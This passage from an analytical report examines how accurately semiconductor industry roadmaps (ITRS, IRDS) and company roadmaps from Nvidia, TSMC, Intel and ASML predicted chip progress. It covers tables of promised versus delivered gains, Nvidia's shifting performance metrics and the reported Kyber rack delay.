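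The defense correctly explains why dimensions stopped being a good measure, but it doesn't justify the names. If each new name stood for a fixed amount of overall improvement, each generation would have to improve about as much as the last. The roadmap's targets show that this didn't happen. Between 2015 and 2020, the targets for improvement per generation fell by half for speed, from 50% to 30% for energy, and by more than half for cost savings. Tom Conte, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, said of the transistors made since 2005 that "they're really not all that much better", in an interview quoted by HPCwire. Given the evidence above, that is too harsh, but the gain per generation clearly shrank and the names didn't reflect it.

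The roadmaps hid the slowdown much less than the node names did. The 2013 table lists the name, half-pitch, gate length and memory-cell size for the same years, and its first two rows are enough to show that the name and the half-pitch had diverged. The table's mistake was to tie memory-cell size to the half-pitch with a fixed formula, which ruled out the possibility that one would stall and the other would not.

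### What stalled, what slowed and what continued

| Trend | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gate length | Slowed, then nearly stalled after 2014 | 20 nm in 2014, 18 in 2019 (Intel) |
| Gate pitch | Nearly stalled after 2019 | 54 nm in 2019, 48–50 in 2025 |
| SRAM cell area | Stalled after 2020 | 0.021 square micrometers in 2020, 0.018–0.021 in 2025 |
| Density of a whole processor | Slowed | Doubling assumed in 2001; 1.3 and then 1.15 in TSMC's last two generations |
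| Metal half-pitch in processors | Paused from 2010 to 2013, then continued | 40 nm in 2013, about 12 in 2023 |
| Density of flash memory | Continued | 24 layers in 2013, 96 by 2020 |
| Node names | Continued | Each about 0.7 times the last |

The half-pitch row is the most surprising, because half-pitch fell from 40 to 12 nanometers in ten years, or about 11% a year, the same long-term rate that the 2001 edition assumed. The 40 and 12 nanometer figures are for different layers of wiring, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. Intel used wider wires in 18A, which suggests that firms no longer need to shrink this dimension in every generation.

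By the definitions used for clock speed, the 2001 edition missed the slowdown in gate length, later editions admitted it in steps, and the 2015 edition foresaw the near-stall around 2021. The 2013 edition missed the stall in SRAM. Processor density is a masked slowdown rather than a masked stall, because chips kept getting denser while the firms' node names hid the slower pace. In 2020, the step from "7" to "5" gave little indication of whether progress was ending. The fall in the target for area reduction, from 50% per generation to 30%, was a much better clue.

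## Whether the roadmap predicted the pace or set it, and why it ended

In the 1990s, by contrast, the American roadmap underestimated progress. The tables in its 1994 edition projected that dimensions would shrink to 0.7 times their previous size every three years, but chip makers soon needed only about two years for each such reduction.

Each step shrinks a dimension to about 0.7 times its previous size, so two steps halve it. If a step takes T years, the yearly change is 0.5<sup>1/(2T)</sup> − 1. Kahng's 2002 slides show this as a fall of 10.9% a year for a three-year cycle and 15.9% for a two-year cycle. Over six years, the slower pace allows two steps and the faster pace allows three. The 1994 edition projected a fall from 350 nanometers in 1995 to 180 in 2001, but the industry reached 130 that year, a full generation ahead.

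The industry beat the roadmap on feature size, but the same table was far too optimistic about the capacity of memory chips. According to Kyu's copy of the table in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, the first 64-gigabit DRAM chip would ship in 2010. The largest DRAM chips in production that year held 4 gigabits, and Samsung did not unveil a 32-gigabit one until 2023. With the 70-nanometer features in the table, the cells of a 64-gigabit chip would have covered more than 1,200 square millimeters. Manufacturers mostly used finer features to make chips smaller and cheaper instead.

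### How a schedule can make itself true

A new generation of chips needs lithography machines, coatings, measuring tools and design software at the same time. A supplier that develops its part early earns nothing until the others are ready. If all the suppliers work from the same published date, each can invest with less risk, so everything is more likely to be ready by then.

Chip makers then have a reason to beat the date. Their rivals can read the same table and buy the same machines, so arriving on time gives no advantage. A firm that wants a lead presses its suppliers for earlier delivery. Once leading firms have moved ahead, the next edition starts from the new position, and suppliers plan for the earlier dates. Combining Kyu's copy of the 1994 table with Kahng's slides shows how the dates moved:

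| Feature size or half-pitch (nanometers) | 1994 edition | 1999 edition | 2001 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2001 | 1999 | – |
| 130 | 2004 | 2002 | 2001 |
| 100 | 2007 | 2005 | 2003 |
| 70 | 2010 | 2008 | 2006 |

The 1999 edition moved every date two years earlier to reflect the progress chip makers had already made, but kept the three-year steps on the assumption that the faster pace would not last.

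The economist Dale Jorgenson asked Robert Doering about this error in the 2001 discussion recorded by the National Academies. Doering answered that the two-year cycle was purely competitive, though the roadmap might have encouraged it by putting "a stake in the ground" for people to try to pass. He thought the industry could not develop a generation in much less than two years.

The same discussion gives direct evidence that suppliers followed the roadmap's dates. Another economist, David Mowery, said that equipment makers had timed their move to 300-millimeter wafers by the roadmap. Chip makers moved later than planned, partly because of the industry's business cycle, and the suppliers had to carry the cost of machines they had developed too early. Mowery also warned that a consensus may suppress less orthodox alternatives.

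### What historians and economists have found

In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer (2020) argues that Intel deliberately used the roadmaps to give the industry a common direction and pace. Lécuyer's sources include Gordon Moore's papers, speeches by Intel's Andrew Grove and interviews with engineers. Intel could keep up with Moore's law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps. Lécuyer concludes that this strategy helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

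This is good evidence of what Intel intended, but the effect is harder to establish because Intel's two-year cycle predates the first shared roadmap. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) dates the decision to adopt that cycle to 1989, when Intel was trailing Japanese manufacturers. Intel's factories began copying each new process exactly from the development group, which saved a year per generation but made the wafers more expensive. Moore told Fortune (2002) that this practice let Intel "set a faster pace of innovation for our competitors to keep up with".

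*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) compares the dates when Intel and the memory makers first used each generation. Intel was two years behind in 1989, three in 1991 and one in 1995, and it caught up in 1997. (Gargini remembers the 1989 gap as four years.) Intel was therefore already on a two-year cycle when the 1994 edition of the roadmap set out three-year steps. The roadmap's tables were based on memory chips, whose makers were still on a three-year cycle.

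Flamm nonetheless gives the roadmap substantial credit. SEMATECH had sponsored it to speed up new manufacturing technology, and Flamm judges that explicit coordination "apparently succeeded" in this for over a decade. The pace has a large effect on cost. If processing a given area of silicon always costs the same, halving a transistor's area every three years cuts its cost by 21% a year, and halving it every two years raises that to 29%.

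Flamm's case rests largely on timing, which is disputed. Roadmaps at first put the industry's switch to a two-year cycle in 1995, but those published after 2004 put it in 1998. Flamm finds the argument for the mid-1990s more persuasive. That date makes it harder to argue that the roadmap caused the switch, because suppliers would have had only about three years to respond to the first edition.

In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that researchers treated the law as a natural trajectory and almost never asked what caused it. Mollick checks the popular idea that the law was a self-fulfilling prophecy against the industry's record, and gives more weight to foreign competition.

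Most likely, competition set the pace and the roadmap helped suppliers keep up. Nobody can separate the two effects precisely, because Intel was both the strongest competitor and one of the roadmap's main sponsors.

### What coordination could not do

Coordination worked best when researchers already had a candidate solution. Gargini recalls that SEMATECH declined in 2000 to build prototypes of the new transistor technologies the roadmap called for. IMEC, a Belgian research center, agreed to build them, and SEMATECH paid it $12 million for a three-year project on high-k insulators and metal gates, which reached the market in 2007. Gargini chaired the roadmap and has an interest in crediting it, but his account at least shows how a roadmap entry could lead to a contract and then a product.

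Clock speed stalled even though the roadmap published dates for further increases. The roadmap's date for a more compact memory cell also kept slipping, though this is less well known. Kyu lists the cell areas from eight editions, and in several of them the area drops by 40–46% in a single step, which is consistent with a change of layout from a cell of six times the square of the half-pitch to one of four times. The 2009 edition put this drop in 2011, the 2011 edition in 2013, the 2013 edition in 2016 and the 2017 IRDS by 2021, so the expected wait grew from two years to four.

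Kyu counts the cell-size row as a success because by 2013 researchers had overcome a barrier that the 2001 edition marked in red. The 2013 cell was only about 15% larger than the 2001 target, but it was that small because of finer features. The compact layout in the 2001 tables had still not been achieved.

A larger test began in the mid-2000s, when chip firms and governments set up the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to find a replacement for the standard transistor. Khan (2017) reports in *Scaling Moore's Wall* that no one had found one by the end of 2017. Shared goals and money can speed up a solution that is nearly ready, but they are much less effective when nobody knows what the solution is.

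### What a fulfilled target proves

If an industry works toward a number in a published roadmap and reaches it, the result alone doesn't show why the number was right. The roadmap's authors may have understood the technology well, extended a trend that happened to continue, or published a number that came true because others worked toward it.

Meeting a roadmap target can be weak evidence that a group understands a technology's limits. Suppose, for illustration, that groups that understand the limits meet 80% of their targets, while groups that only extend the trend meet 70%, because the whole industry is working to the schedule. If a reader starts out thinking that a group is equally likely to be either kind, one met target raises the probability that it understands the limits from 50% to 53%, and five independent ones in a row raise it to only 66%. Correctly predicting when a trend will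 break can be much stronger evidence. If groups that understand the limits manage this 40% of the time and the others 5%, one success raises the probability from 50% to 89%.

The most informative entries are therefore those that depart from the trend or that nobody was trying to bring about. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) gives an example of each. Firms were working hard to beat the roadmap's dates, and new generations tended to arrive early. But the roadmap had also projected that memory would fill 94% of a chip's area by 2014. That forecast depended on how designers would use their transistors, and it failed because they found many uses for logic.

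Even a forecast of a stall can be partly self-fulfilling. If suppliers believe gates will stop shrinking in 2021, they may stop developing the tools to shrink them. For this reason, the 2015 edition's forecast about gate length deserves slightly less credit, though it also rested on physical limits that suppliers' beliefs could not change.

### Roadmaps compared with extrapolation

A roadmap should at least predict better than a simple extrapolation of past trends. The table below extrapolates from the 2001 edition's starting values at the fast pace of the time, so that every two years lengths shrink to 0.7 times their previous value and clock speed doubles. It compares the results with the 2001 projections and with what happened.

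| Value in 2016 | Two-year pace continued | 2001 edition | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory half-pitch (nanometers) | 10 | 22 | About 23 |
| Gate length (nanometers) | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| Clock frequency (GHz) | About 300 | 28.8 | 4.0 |

The roadmap was more accurate in all three comparisons, and its half-pitch figure was excellent. But extending the three-year cycle that was the industry's norm from the 1970s to the mid-1990s gives a half-pitch of 23 nanometers with no expert input. It also gives a gate length of about 11 nanometers, slightly more accurate than the roadmap's 9. For lengths, choosing the right past period to extend mattered more than the work of 839 experts. For clock speed, the experts improved the forecast a great deal by noticing that pipeline stages could not keep getting shorter, but a forecast of no change from 2001 would have been much more accurate.

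Newer editions were not always more accurate either. The 2017 IRDS put that year's memory cell at 0.00265 square micrometers. The 2003 edition, following a smooth trend, had predicted 0.0025 14 years earlier. The 2013 edition, only four years ahead, predicted 0.0016 because experts expected the compact layout to have arrived by then.

Simple extrapolation has done well before. Moore's 1965 projection for 1975 was off by only one doubling out of ten, since Intel was by then preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Moore then foresaw the slowdown by examining what had caused the trend and how much more growth each cause could provide. Kyu recounts that Moore split the past growth into a factor of 640 from larger chips and finer features and a factor of 100 from cleverer circuits and devices, and judged that the second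 source had only about a factor of four left.

Few people seem to have systematically checked the roadmaps' projections against what happened. Khan plots processor projections from five editions published between 1992 and 2001 against real processors. This is a useful check on one product, but it leaves out the editions published after clock speeds stalled, and three or four rows from a table of dozens can't establish a general error rate.

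### Why the shared roadmap ended

Rising factory costs reduced the number of firms that needed a roadmap for the most advanced chips. According to Gargini, a fully equipped factory cost $600–800 million in the 1990s and well over $2 billion by 2003, after the move to 300-millimeter wafers. Kyu gives $14 billion for 2015. Companies with about $1 billion in yearly revenue could no longer afford their own factories, so many turned to contract manufacturers such as TSMC.

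In 2001, 19 companies were making or developing leading-edge logic chips. By 2016 only Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries were left, and GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018. With so few chipmakers to serve, a supplier can ask each one privately what it will need and when. The chipmakers also have more to lose from talking in front of each other. An average of 19 firms' figures reveals little about any one of them, but if there are only three, each firm can subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about the other two.

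Firms also became less willing to share data, as Kahng found when students had to model transistors that companies had already built. In slides for a talk also titled *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2017) warned that private data on chips were getting worse outside the roadmap too, probably because of consolidation.

Flamm reports that Intel and others apparently withdrew from the ITRS in about 2012, and calls that year's roadmap the last official one. But full editions followed for 2013 and 2015, so the process seems to have continued after those firms left.

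Gargini describes the end of the ITRS more favorably. By 2011 the industry had solved the crisis of the late 1990s, and some people felt that it no longer needed the roadmap. Companies that design chips but don't manufacture them, such as Apple and Qualcomm, had also gained influence, and they cared more about whole systems than about transistor dimensions. Both explanations are probably right, since a firm that sees less benefit in a shared plan will also be less willing to reveal its secrets for it.

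### Was falling participation a warning?

Intel reportedly stopped contributing to the roadmap about two years before the two-year cycle ended. Flamm dates that end to 2014 and the 14-nanometer generation. Intel's gates almost stopped shrinking at the same time. The timing suggests that Intel may have left because it expected to miss the public schedule.

But the number of leading firms had been falling since the early 2000s, through a decade in which features kept shrinking quickly, so treating each departure as a sign of an approaching stall would have raised several false alarms. A firm may also leave because it is ahead and wants to hide its lead. The number of volunteers rose by 12% between the 2001 and 2003 editions, just before clock speed stalled, so no one could have foreseen that stall from participation figures.

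Falling participation is better evidence about costs. If only the largest firms can afford the next generation, fewer firms have to earn more money from each generation, and a slowdown becomes more likely for economic reasons. Flamm finds that prices for memory chips, contract-made chips and Intel processors fell much more slowly in the decade before the study, which was a more direct warning of a slowdown than falling participation.

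### What replaced it

The IRDS continued the public tables. The 15 teams for its 2023 edition covered shrinking chips, lithography, factories and packaging, as the ITRS had, but also quantum computing, data storage and the computers in autonomous machines. Gargini's 2023 overview put the half-pitch at 10 nanometers in 2025 and scheduled gate-all-around transistors for 2024–25, which was about right for TSMC and Intel.

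The weakness of the ITRS's successor, the IRDS, is its membership. In 2023 the committee that agrees its forecasts had seven members, all from Europe, Japan and the United States. Korea and Taiwan had seats on the ITRS committee but had none on the 2023 committee, although they are home to Samsung and TSMC, two of the three firms that make the newest chips. The IRDS forecasts for those chips may still be good.

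Individual firms' plans have taken over much of the roadmap's role for investors and suppliers. These plans are often more reliable about the next product, because the firm has already ordered the machines for it. But they seldom extend 15 years ahead, and no rival or supplier has to agree to the numbers. The loss of shared long-range forecasts matters most for spotting a stall. The trouble with supply voltage showed up in revisions to the roadmap's distant figures, but a firm that announces only its next two or three generations publishes no such figures.

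## Chip and factory roadmaps from Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and ASML

In March 2025 Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, published a schedule for its next three generations: Rubin in the second half of 2026, Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027 and Feynman in 2028. The schedule gave computing speeds for the first two, but little more than a name and a year for Feynman. By contrast, the 2001 edition of the ITRS listed dozens of physical values for each generation it projected up to 2016.

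### What a company roadmap leaves out

Companies usually announce products two to four years ahead, whereas the ITRS covered about 15 years. TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and most other designers, announced its N3 process ("3 nanometers") about two and a half years before production began.

Company roadmaps also list product names instead of physical values. A reader of the 2005 ITRS could compare the rows for clock frequency, voltage and power and see that they conflicted. Nvidia's entry "Feynman, 2028" gives only a name and a year, so readers can't check it in the same way.

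Companies also don't color roadmap entries red, and their closest equivalent is a risk warning in a financial report. In July 2025 Intel told investors in its quarterly report that it might pause or abandon 14A (the generation after 18A) and all later generations if it couldn't find a major outside customer. Three months earlier it had presented 14A as the next step on its roadmap, due in 2027, without that warning.

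Engineers wrote the ITRS for other engineers, whereas companies write their roadmaps for customers and investors. An NVIDIA brochure for its March 2026 conference advertises "visibility" of at least $1 trillion through 2027 from Blackwell and Rubin alone, next to admiring press quotes.

These roadmaps still do some of the coordinating that the ITRS did. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief executive Jensen Huang explained why the company had forecast its growth a full year ahead for the first time. He said customers now have to secure land and power two or three years in advance, and he wanted them, the suppliers and the shareholders to plan from the same numbers.

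### Reasons to promise too much or too little

A customer who expects a much better chip next year may wait for it instead of buying from a rival. Suppliers won't build capacity for a product they doubt, and investors pay more for companies they expect to grow. Intel announced its most ambitious schedule in 2021, when it was seeking government subsidies and outside customers for its factories.

Firms also have reasons to be cautious about what they announce. If Nvidia promotes Rubin too heavily, customers may stop ordering Blackwell, the generation before it. A missed date can leave a customer with an empty building, and it can also be expensive for the firm. Intel's shares fell 16% in a day in July 2020 after it announced a delay to its 7-nanometer generation.

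Near-term promises carry the heaviest penalties, so they are probably the most careful. In the August call, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its fiscal year 2028, which roughly covers calendar 2027. Huang said demand was growing much faster, but Nvidia had the supply to "confidently deliver" 70%. By November, Nvidia had raised the forecast to about 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

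American law reduces the legal risk of making optimistic forecasts. Under a 1995 statute, shareholders generally can't sue over a forward-looking statement that turns out wrong if the firm labeled it as one and added meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. In 2021 an appeals court applied this protection to Tesla, which had said it was "on track" to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 and then missed the goal. Nvidia opened its August call with the standard warning and said it had no obligation to update its statements except where the law requires it. Readers therefore can't assume that a product's announced date still holds just because the firm has said nothing more about it.

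The same law gives firms a reason to publish warnings, which is partly why Intel's doubts about 14A became public. But most risk sections list a wide range of possible dangers and repeat the list every quarter. Like the many red cells in the ITRS, these warnings provide little information unless they are new and concern a particular product.

### Promised and delivered

The first column of dates shows the earliest dated promise, with the year the firm made it in brackets. "Delivered" means the start of volume production or, for machines and AI chips, the start of shipments. Except where noted below, the performance figures are the firms' own.

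| Product | Promised for | Delivered | Promised gain | Delivered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 10 nm | 2015–16 (early 2010s) | 2019 | 2.7 times the density of 14 nm | About that, at lower clock speeds |
| Intel 20A | Early 2024 (2021) | Canceled | 15% more performance per watt than Intel 3 | – |
| Intel 18A | Early 2025 (2021) | Late 2025 | About 27% more than Intel 3 | 15–25%, depending on the test |
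| TSMC N3 | Late 2022 (2020) | December 2022 | 1.7 times the logic density of N5 | 1.6 times in the main version |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 (2022) | Late 2025 | Over 1.1 times the density of N3 | Over 1.15 times |
| TSMC A16 | Late 2026 (2024) | Too early to score | 15–20% less power than N2P | – |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 (2025) | – | Up to 30% less power than N2 | – |
| ASML High-NA EUV | Early 2020s (2016) | December 2023 | 8 nm lines instead of 13 | 8 nm in tests in 2024 |
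| Nvidia Blackwell | Late 2024 (2024) | Late 2024, mostly 2025 | Up to 30 times the H100 | About 2.5 times, like for like |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 (2024) | August 2026 | 3.3 times Blackwell Ultra | 2.3 to 3.5 times |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 (2024) | – | 14 times Blackwell Ultra, per rack | Disputed |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 (2025) | – | No figure at first | – |

TSMC has the best record of meeting its dates, but it has scheduled new generations further apart. Its 7-nanometer process entered production in April 2018, its 5-nanometer process two years later, N3 after another two and a half years and N2 after almost three more. A14 would follow N2 by about three years. TSMC still promises power savings of up to about 30% per full generation. A 30% saving every two years works out to 16% a year, but every three years it is only 11%. The annual improvement has therefore slowed by about a third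 without TSMC missing a date, because delays are counted only against the schedule TSMC set itself.

The start of production is also easier to reach than the ITRS milestone, which required volume output from two companies. The first phones with N3 chips went on sale nine months after TSMC celebrated the start of production.

### Intel's two schedules

Intel's 14-nanometer generation arrived in 2014. In July 2015 the company postponed its 10-nanometer generation to the second half of 2017, and in April 2018 it postponed volume production again, to 2019. In the nearly three years between those announcements, the expected wait fell only from about two years to about one.

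Intel nevertheless claimed to have shipped 10-nanometer processors by the end of 2017. The first one buyers could find, in a laptop in May 2018, had its graphics disabled. A firm can technically meet a commitment this way, and an outsider who checks only whether something shipped will count the commitment as met.

Part of the trouble was that Intel tried to raise density by a factor of 2.7 in one generation, instead of the usual two, to make up for the longer time between generations. If this had worked by 2016, density would have doubled every 1.4 years, but it took until 2019, so the doubling time was about 3.5 years. Bob Swan, then chief executive, admitted in 2019 that Intel had set more aggressive goals just as the work was getting harder.

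Under its next chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, Intel promised in July 2021 to deliver "five nodes in four years": Intel 7, Intel 4, Intel 3, 20A and 18A. Only Intel 4 and 20A were wholly new generations, which works out to Intel's old pace of one every two years. Intel 7 was a new name for a version of the 10-nanometer process that was almost ready, Intel 3 refined Intel 4, and 18A refined 20A.

Intel 4 products reached buyers in December 2023 and Intel 3 products in mid-2024, each at least six months after its planned date. But the planned dates were for when a process was "manufacturing ready", which let Intel say it had met them. In September 2024 Intel canceled 20A, had TSMC make the processors planned for it, and moved its engineers to 18A. Intel had brought the date for 18A forward to late 2024, but volume production began in October 2025 and laptops went on sale in January 2026. The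 slip from the original plan was less than a year.

This is a much better record than Intel had at 10 nanometers, although the advertised gains shrank. Intel had promised 15% more performance per watt from 20A and another 10% from 18A, or about 27% combined. It later advertised 15% for the two steps together. The measured gain also depends on the test. An Intel paper in 2025 reported that one block of a processor ran 18% or 25% faster, depending on the voltage.

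### High-NA EUV

ASML's newest lithography machines raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. By the formula for the smallest half-pitch, this means lines can be 40% finer with the same light. In 2016, when ASML invested in the lens maker Zeiss to develop the optics, it expected the machines in the first few years of the 2020s. It shipped the first one to Intel at the end of 2023. That was slightly late at most, a far better result than with the first EUV machines.

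Chip makers then took longer than planned to start using High-NA EUV machines. ASML and Intel announced in January 2022 that production with High-NA would start in 2025. Intel instead used older EUV machines for its 18A process and moved High-NA to 14A. TSMC said it did not need the new machines for A16 or A14. By 2025, ASML expected High-NA to be widely used in about 2027 or 2028.

Cost explains much of the late adoption. A High-NA machine costs about €350 million, and each exposure covers half the area of an older machine's exposure. The largest AI chips nearly fill the older machine's area, so a factory would have to join two exposures precisely or the designers would have to split the chip. Chip makers can instead use multiple patterning on machines they already own. The late adoption is therefore weak evidence of a stall, since nobody has had to postpone a generation for lack of the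 machine.

ASML's speed ratings also cannot be compared directly, because they are based on different doses of light, and a higher dose takes longer. The company rated the first model at 185 wafers an hour and its successor at 175, yet described the successor as 60% more productive.

### Nvidia's performance figures

In 2024 Nvidia presented Blackwell as 1,000 times faster than its 2016 chip, comparing 20,000 trillion operations a second with 19 trillion. Three changes in what Nvidia counted account for most of the difference.

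The 2016 figure was for 16-bit numbers and the Blackwell figure for 4-bit ones. Halving the number of bits lets the same silicon do roughly twice as many operations, though each is less precise. The Blackwell figure also assumed sparsity, a method that skips half of the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. Most AI models don't use it. And Blackwell has two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, which Nvidia sells as a single GPU, its main type of AI chip.

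| Comparison | Gain, 2016–2024 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| As presented | 1,053 times | 139% |
| Without sparsity | 526 times | 119% |
| Also at 16 bits | 132 times | 84% |
| Also per die | 66 times | 69% |

The last row isn't the only one that shows a real gain, since a model that works well with 4-bit numbers does run faster. But chipmakers can repeat the cut from 16 bits to 4 at most once, because a number needs at least one bit. By Moore's 1975 test of how much growth each source has left, lower precision can supply at most another factor of four.

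Nvidia's claim that Blackwell was up to 30 times as fast as its predecessor, the H100, was for running one very large model. It compared Blackwell chips in groups of 72, using 4-bit numbers, with H100s in much smaller groups, using 8-bit numbers. When both use 8-bit numbers without sparsity, a Blackwell package is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and has twice as many dies.

Rubin is easier to check because Nvidia gave figures in March 2025 and again at the launch in January 2026. The 2025 plan for a rack of 72 packages works out to 50 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second) per package with 4-bit numbers and 16.7 with 8-bit ones. At launch, the 8-bit figure was 17.5, slightly better than planned. For 4-bit numbers Nvidia gave two figures, 50 for running models and 35 for training them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that, without sparsity, Rubin is roughly 3.5 times as fast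 as GB200, the first Blackwell system, at both precisions. That matches the figure of 35, since GB200 reaches 10 petaflops at 4 bits. The figure of 50 relies on circuits that compress data as the chip works. Rubin therefore either met the 4-bit target or fell 30% short of it, depending on whether the compression counts.

By August 2026 Nvidia was using another measure. It told investors that the full Vera Rubin system had 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell Ultra and cut the cost of each token (a unit of AI text, roughly a word) by a factor of 35. Throughput depends on memory, networking and software as well as the chip, and Nvidia had also begun to count a second kind of processor, from its partner Groq, as part of Vera Rubin. The 30-fold and 35-fold figures probably describe different workloads. Nvidia said on the same call that its revenue per gigawatt would rise from $25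 billion with Blackwell to $40 billion. If each megawatt of equipment costs more, the cost per token should fall by a smaller factor than throughput rises.

### One label, two machines

Like node names, Nvidia's rack names are not a consistent measure. "NVL" stands for NVLink, the fast connection that lets a group of GPUs work almost as one, and the number gives the size of the group. In 2025 Nvidia switched from counting packages to counting dies, and in 2026 it switched back.

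| Label | Meaning in March 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | A Blackwell rack with 72 packages | A Rubin rack with 72 packages |
| NVL144 | A Rubin rack with 72 packages, 144 dies | A Rubin Ultra rack with 144 packages |
| NVL576 | A Rubin Ultra rack with 144 packages, 576 dies | Eight racks with 576 packages in total |

Nvidia changed the Rubin rack's name from NVL144 to NVL72, although the number of chips stayed the same. It also reused the name NVL576, which first referred to a single rack, for a system of eight racks. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, list the new NVL576 among the multi-rack systems that the company unveiled in March 2026, along with an NVL1152 for Feynman. Anyone checking in 2027 whether NVL576 arrived on time will have to specify which of the two systems they mean.

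### The Kyber dispute

Kyber is the rack Nvidia designed for Rubin Ultra. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* stresses that it is a cabinet, not a chip. Lockwood says the version displayed in March 2026 had 36 sleds with four GPU sockets each, for a total of 144. The existing rack, Oberon, holds 72.

Connecting 144 GPUs with copper cable would take more than 20,000 cables and add over 30% to the weight, according to *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site. Kyber instead uses a circuit board called the midplane, with computing trays plugged into one side and switching trays into the other. The article describes a 78-layer board, made by pressing together three 26-layer boards, with lines no more than 25 micrometers wide.

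On 6 July 2026, about three months after Huang had shown Kyber on stage, SemiAnalysis made these claims in a series of posts:

- Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028, because the midplane was still too hard to manufacture.
- Nvidia had designed a stopgap, two Oberon racks back to back, and then canceled it because cloud companies objected to the odd layout and the work of maintaining it.
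- The eight-rack NVL576 would probably be late or sell only in small numbers, because its optical connections weren't ready.
- Nvidia had dropped the version of Rubin Ultra with four dies per package and kept one with two, which would be about half as fast.

Shares in Asian suppliers fell sharply that day, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment from Quartz (2026). It soon denied the delay elsewhere and described its roadmap as unchanged, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites supply-chain sources in Taiwan who said the problem was unlikely to affect Nvidia's chip roadmap, a narrower claim than saying there was no problem.

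Nvidia has said little about the rack itself since then. Shilov (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin in mid-July but didn't address the reported delay. Nobody mentioned Kyber on the August earnings call, though one analyst asked about Rubin Ultra. In an Nvidia press release on 17 November, Colette Kress, interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, said that "our roadmap is on track". According to Kerravala's summary of that week's call, Rubin Ultra is coming in 2027 and Feynman in 2028.

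Most of these statements fit both accounts, and only the July denial directly contradicts SemiAnalysis. If Nvidia ships Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks in 2027, it will have released a product with that name on time, but Kyber could still be a year late.

SemiAnalysis sells research to investors and has an interest in dramatic news, but its account is specific and it has been right about something similar. In 2024 it described technical problems with Blackwell, revised timelines and hurried replacement systems. Nvidia confirmed the same month that it had changed one of the chip's masks to improve yield, and Huang later said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault. A Kyber delay therefore looks more likely than not. The test is whether customers have working Kyber racks by the end of 2027.

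If SemiAnalysis is right, the change to the product matters more than the date. The March 2025 plan put 576 dies in one Rubin Ultra rack. An Oberon rack with 72 two-die packages has 144, a quarter as many. Wccftech reported that Nvidia had switched to the smaller package because of low yields and warping, but expected Nvidia to keep the promised performance by combining packages on each board. The number of sockets doesn't support that expectation. The original rack needed 144 four-die packages to reach 576 dies. The rack on display in March also had 144 sockets, so with two dies in each it would hold 288.

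Even so, AI computing as a whole would not stall. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin earned $20 billion in its first quarter. Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies brought it into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. SemiAnalysis itself expected Nvidia to make up for Kyber by selling many more Oberon racks. The trend at risk is growth in the number of GPUs within a rack that can work as one machine, which rose from 8 to 72 with Blackwell and would stay at 72 until 2028.

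### When a rival can carry the trend on

SemiAnalysis also thought the delay gave AMD and Google a chance to connect more chips than Nvidia could. Something similar happened during Intel's 10-nanometer delay, which held back Intel and its customers but not the industry. Intel, for decades the leader in manufacturing, released no volume product from a new generation between 2014 and 2019, and someone who watched only Intel might well have announced the end of Moore's law. But TSMC began producing its 7-nanometer chips in 2018, with about 91 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 101 million for Intel's 10-nanometer process. AMD, which bought its processors from TSMC, was selling 7-nanometer desktop chips by July 2019, while Intel's desktop line stayed at 14 nanometers until late 2021.

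How useful a rival chip maker is as a backup depends on whether it can fail for the same reason. In a hypothetical case, each of three chip makers has a 20% chance of getting stuck on a given generation. If their troubles are independent, the chance that all three get stuck is 0.8%. If there is also a 5% chance of a problem that stops all three at once, such as being unable to get a machine they all need, that chance rises to 5.8%, nearly all of it from the shared problem.

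ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. If it couldn't improve them further, chip makers would have no other supplier to turn to. They could still use more exposures per layer, as they did while waiting for EUV, but each further step would cost more.

TSMC is also close to being a sole supplier. It makes the most advanced AI chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google. If Nvidia's Kyber fails, buyers can turn to AMD or Google, but a failure of TSMC's A16 or A14 process would hurt all three companies. Samsung and Intel have processes with comparable specifications, but moving a design to either one means redoing much of it, which can take a year or two, and neither has shown that it could make such chips in TSMC's quantities.

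A capable rival can make up for a supplier's delay only if it also has spare capacity. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips require, but in August 2026 Nvidia described memory prices as extreme and still rising. Huang called the entire supply chain "challenged", and Nvidia expected supply to limit its sales until at least early 2028. When every supplier is running at full capacity, a delay at one reduces total output even if the others can make the same part.

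## Announced data centers compared with what is built

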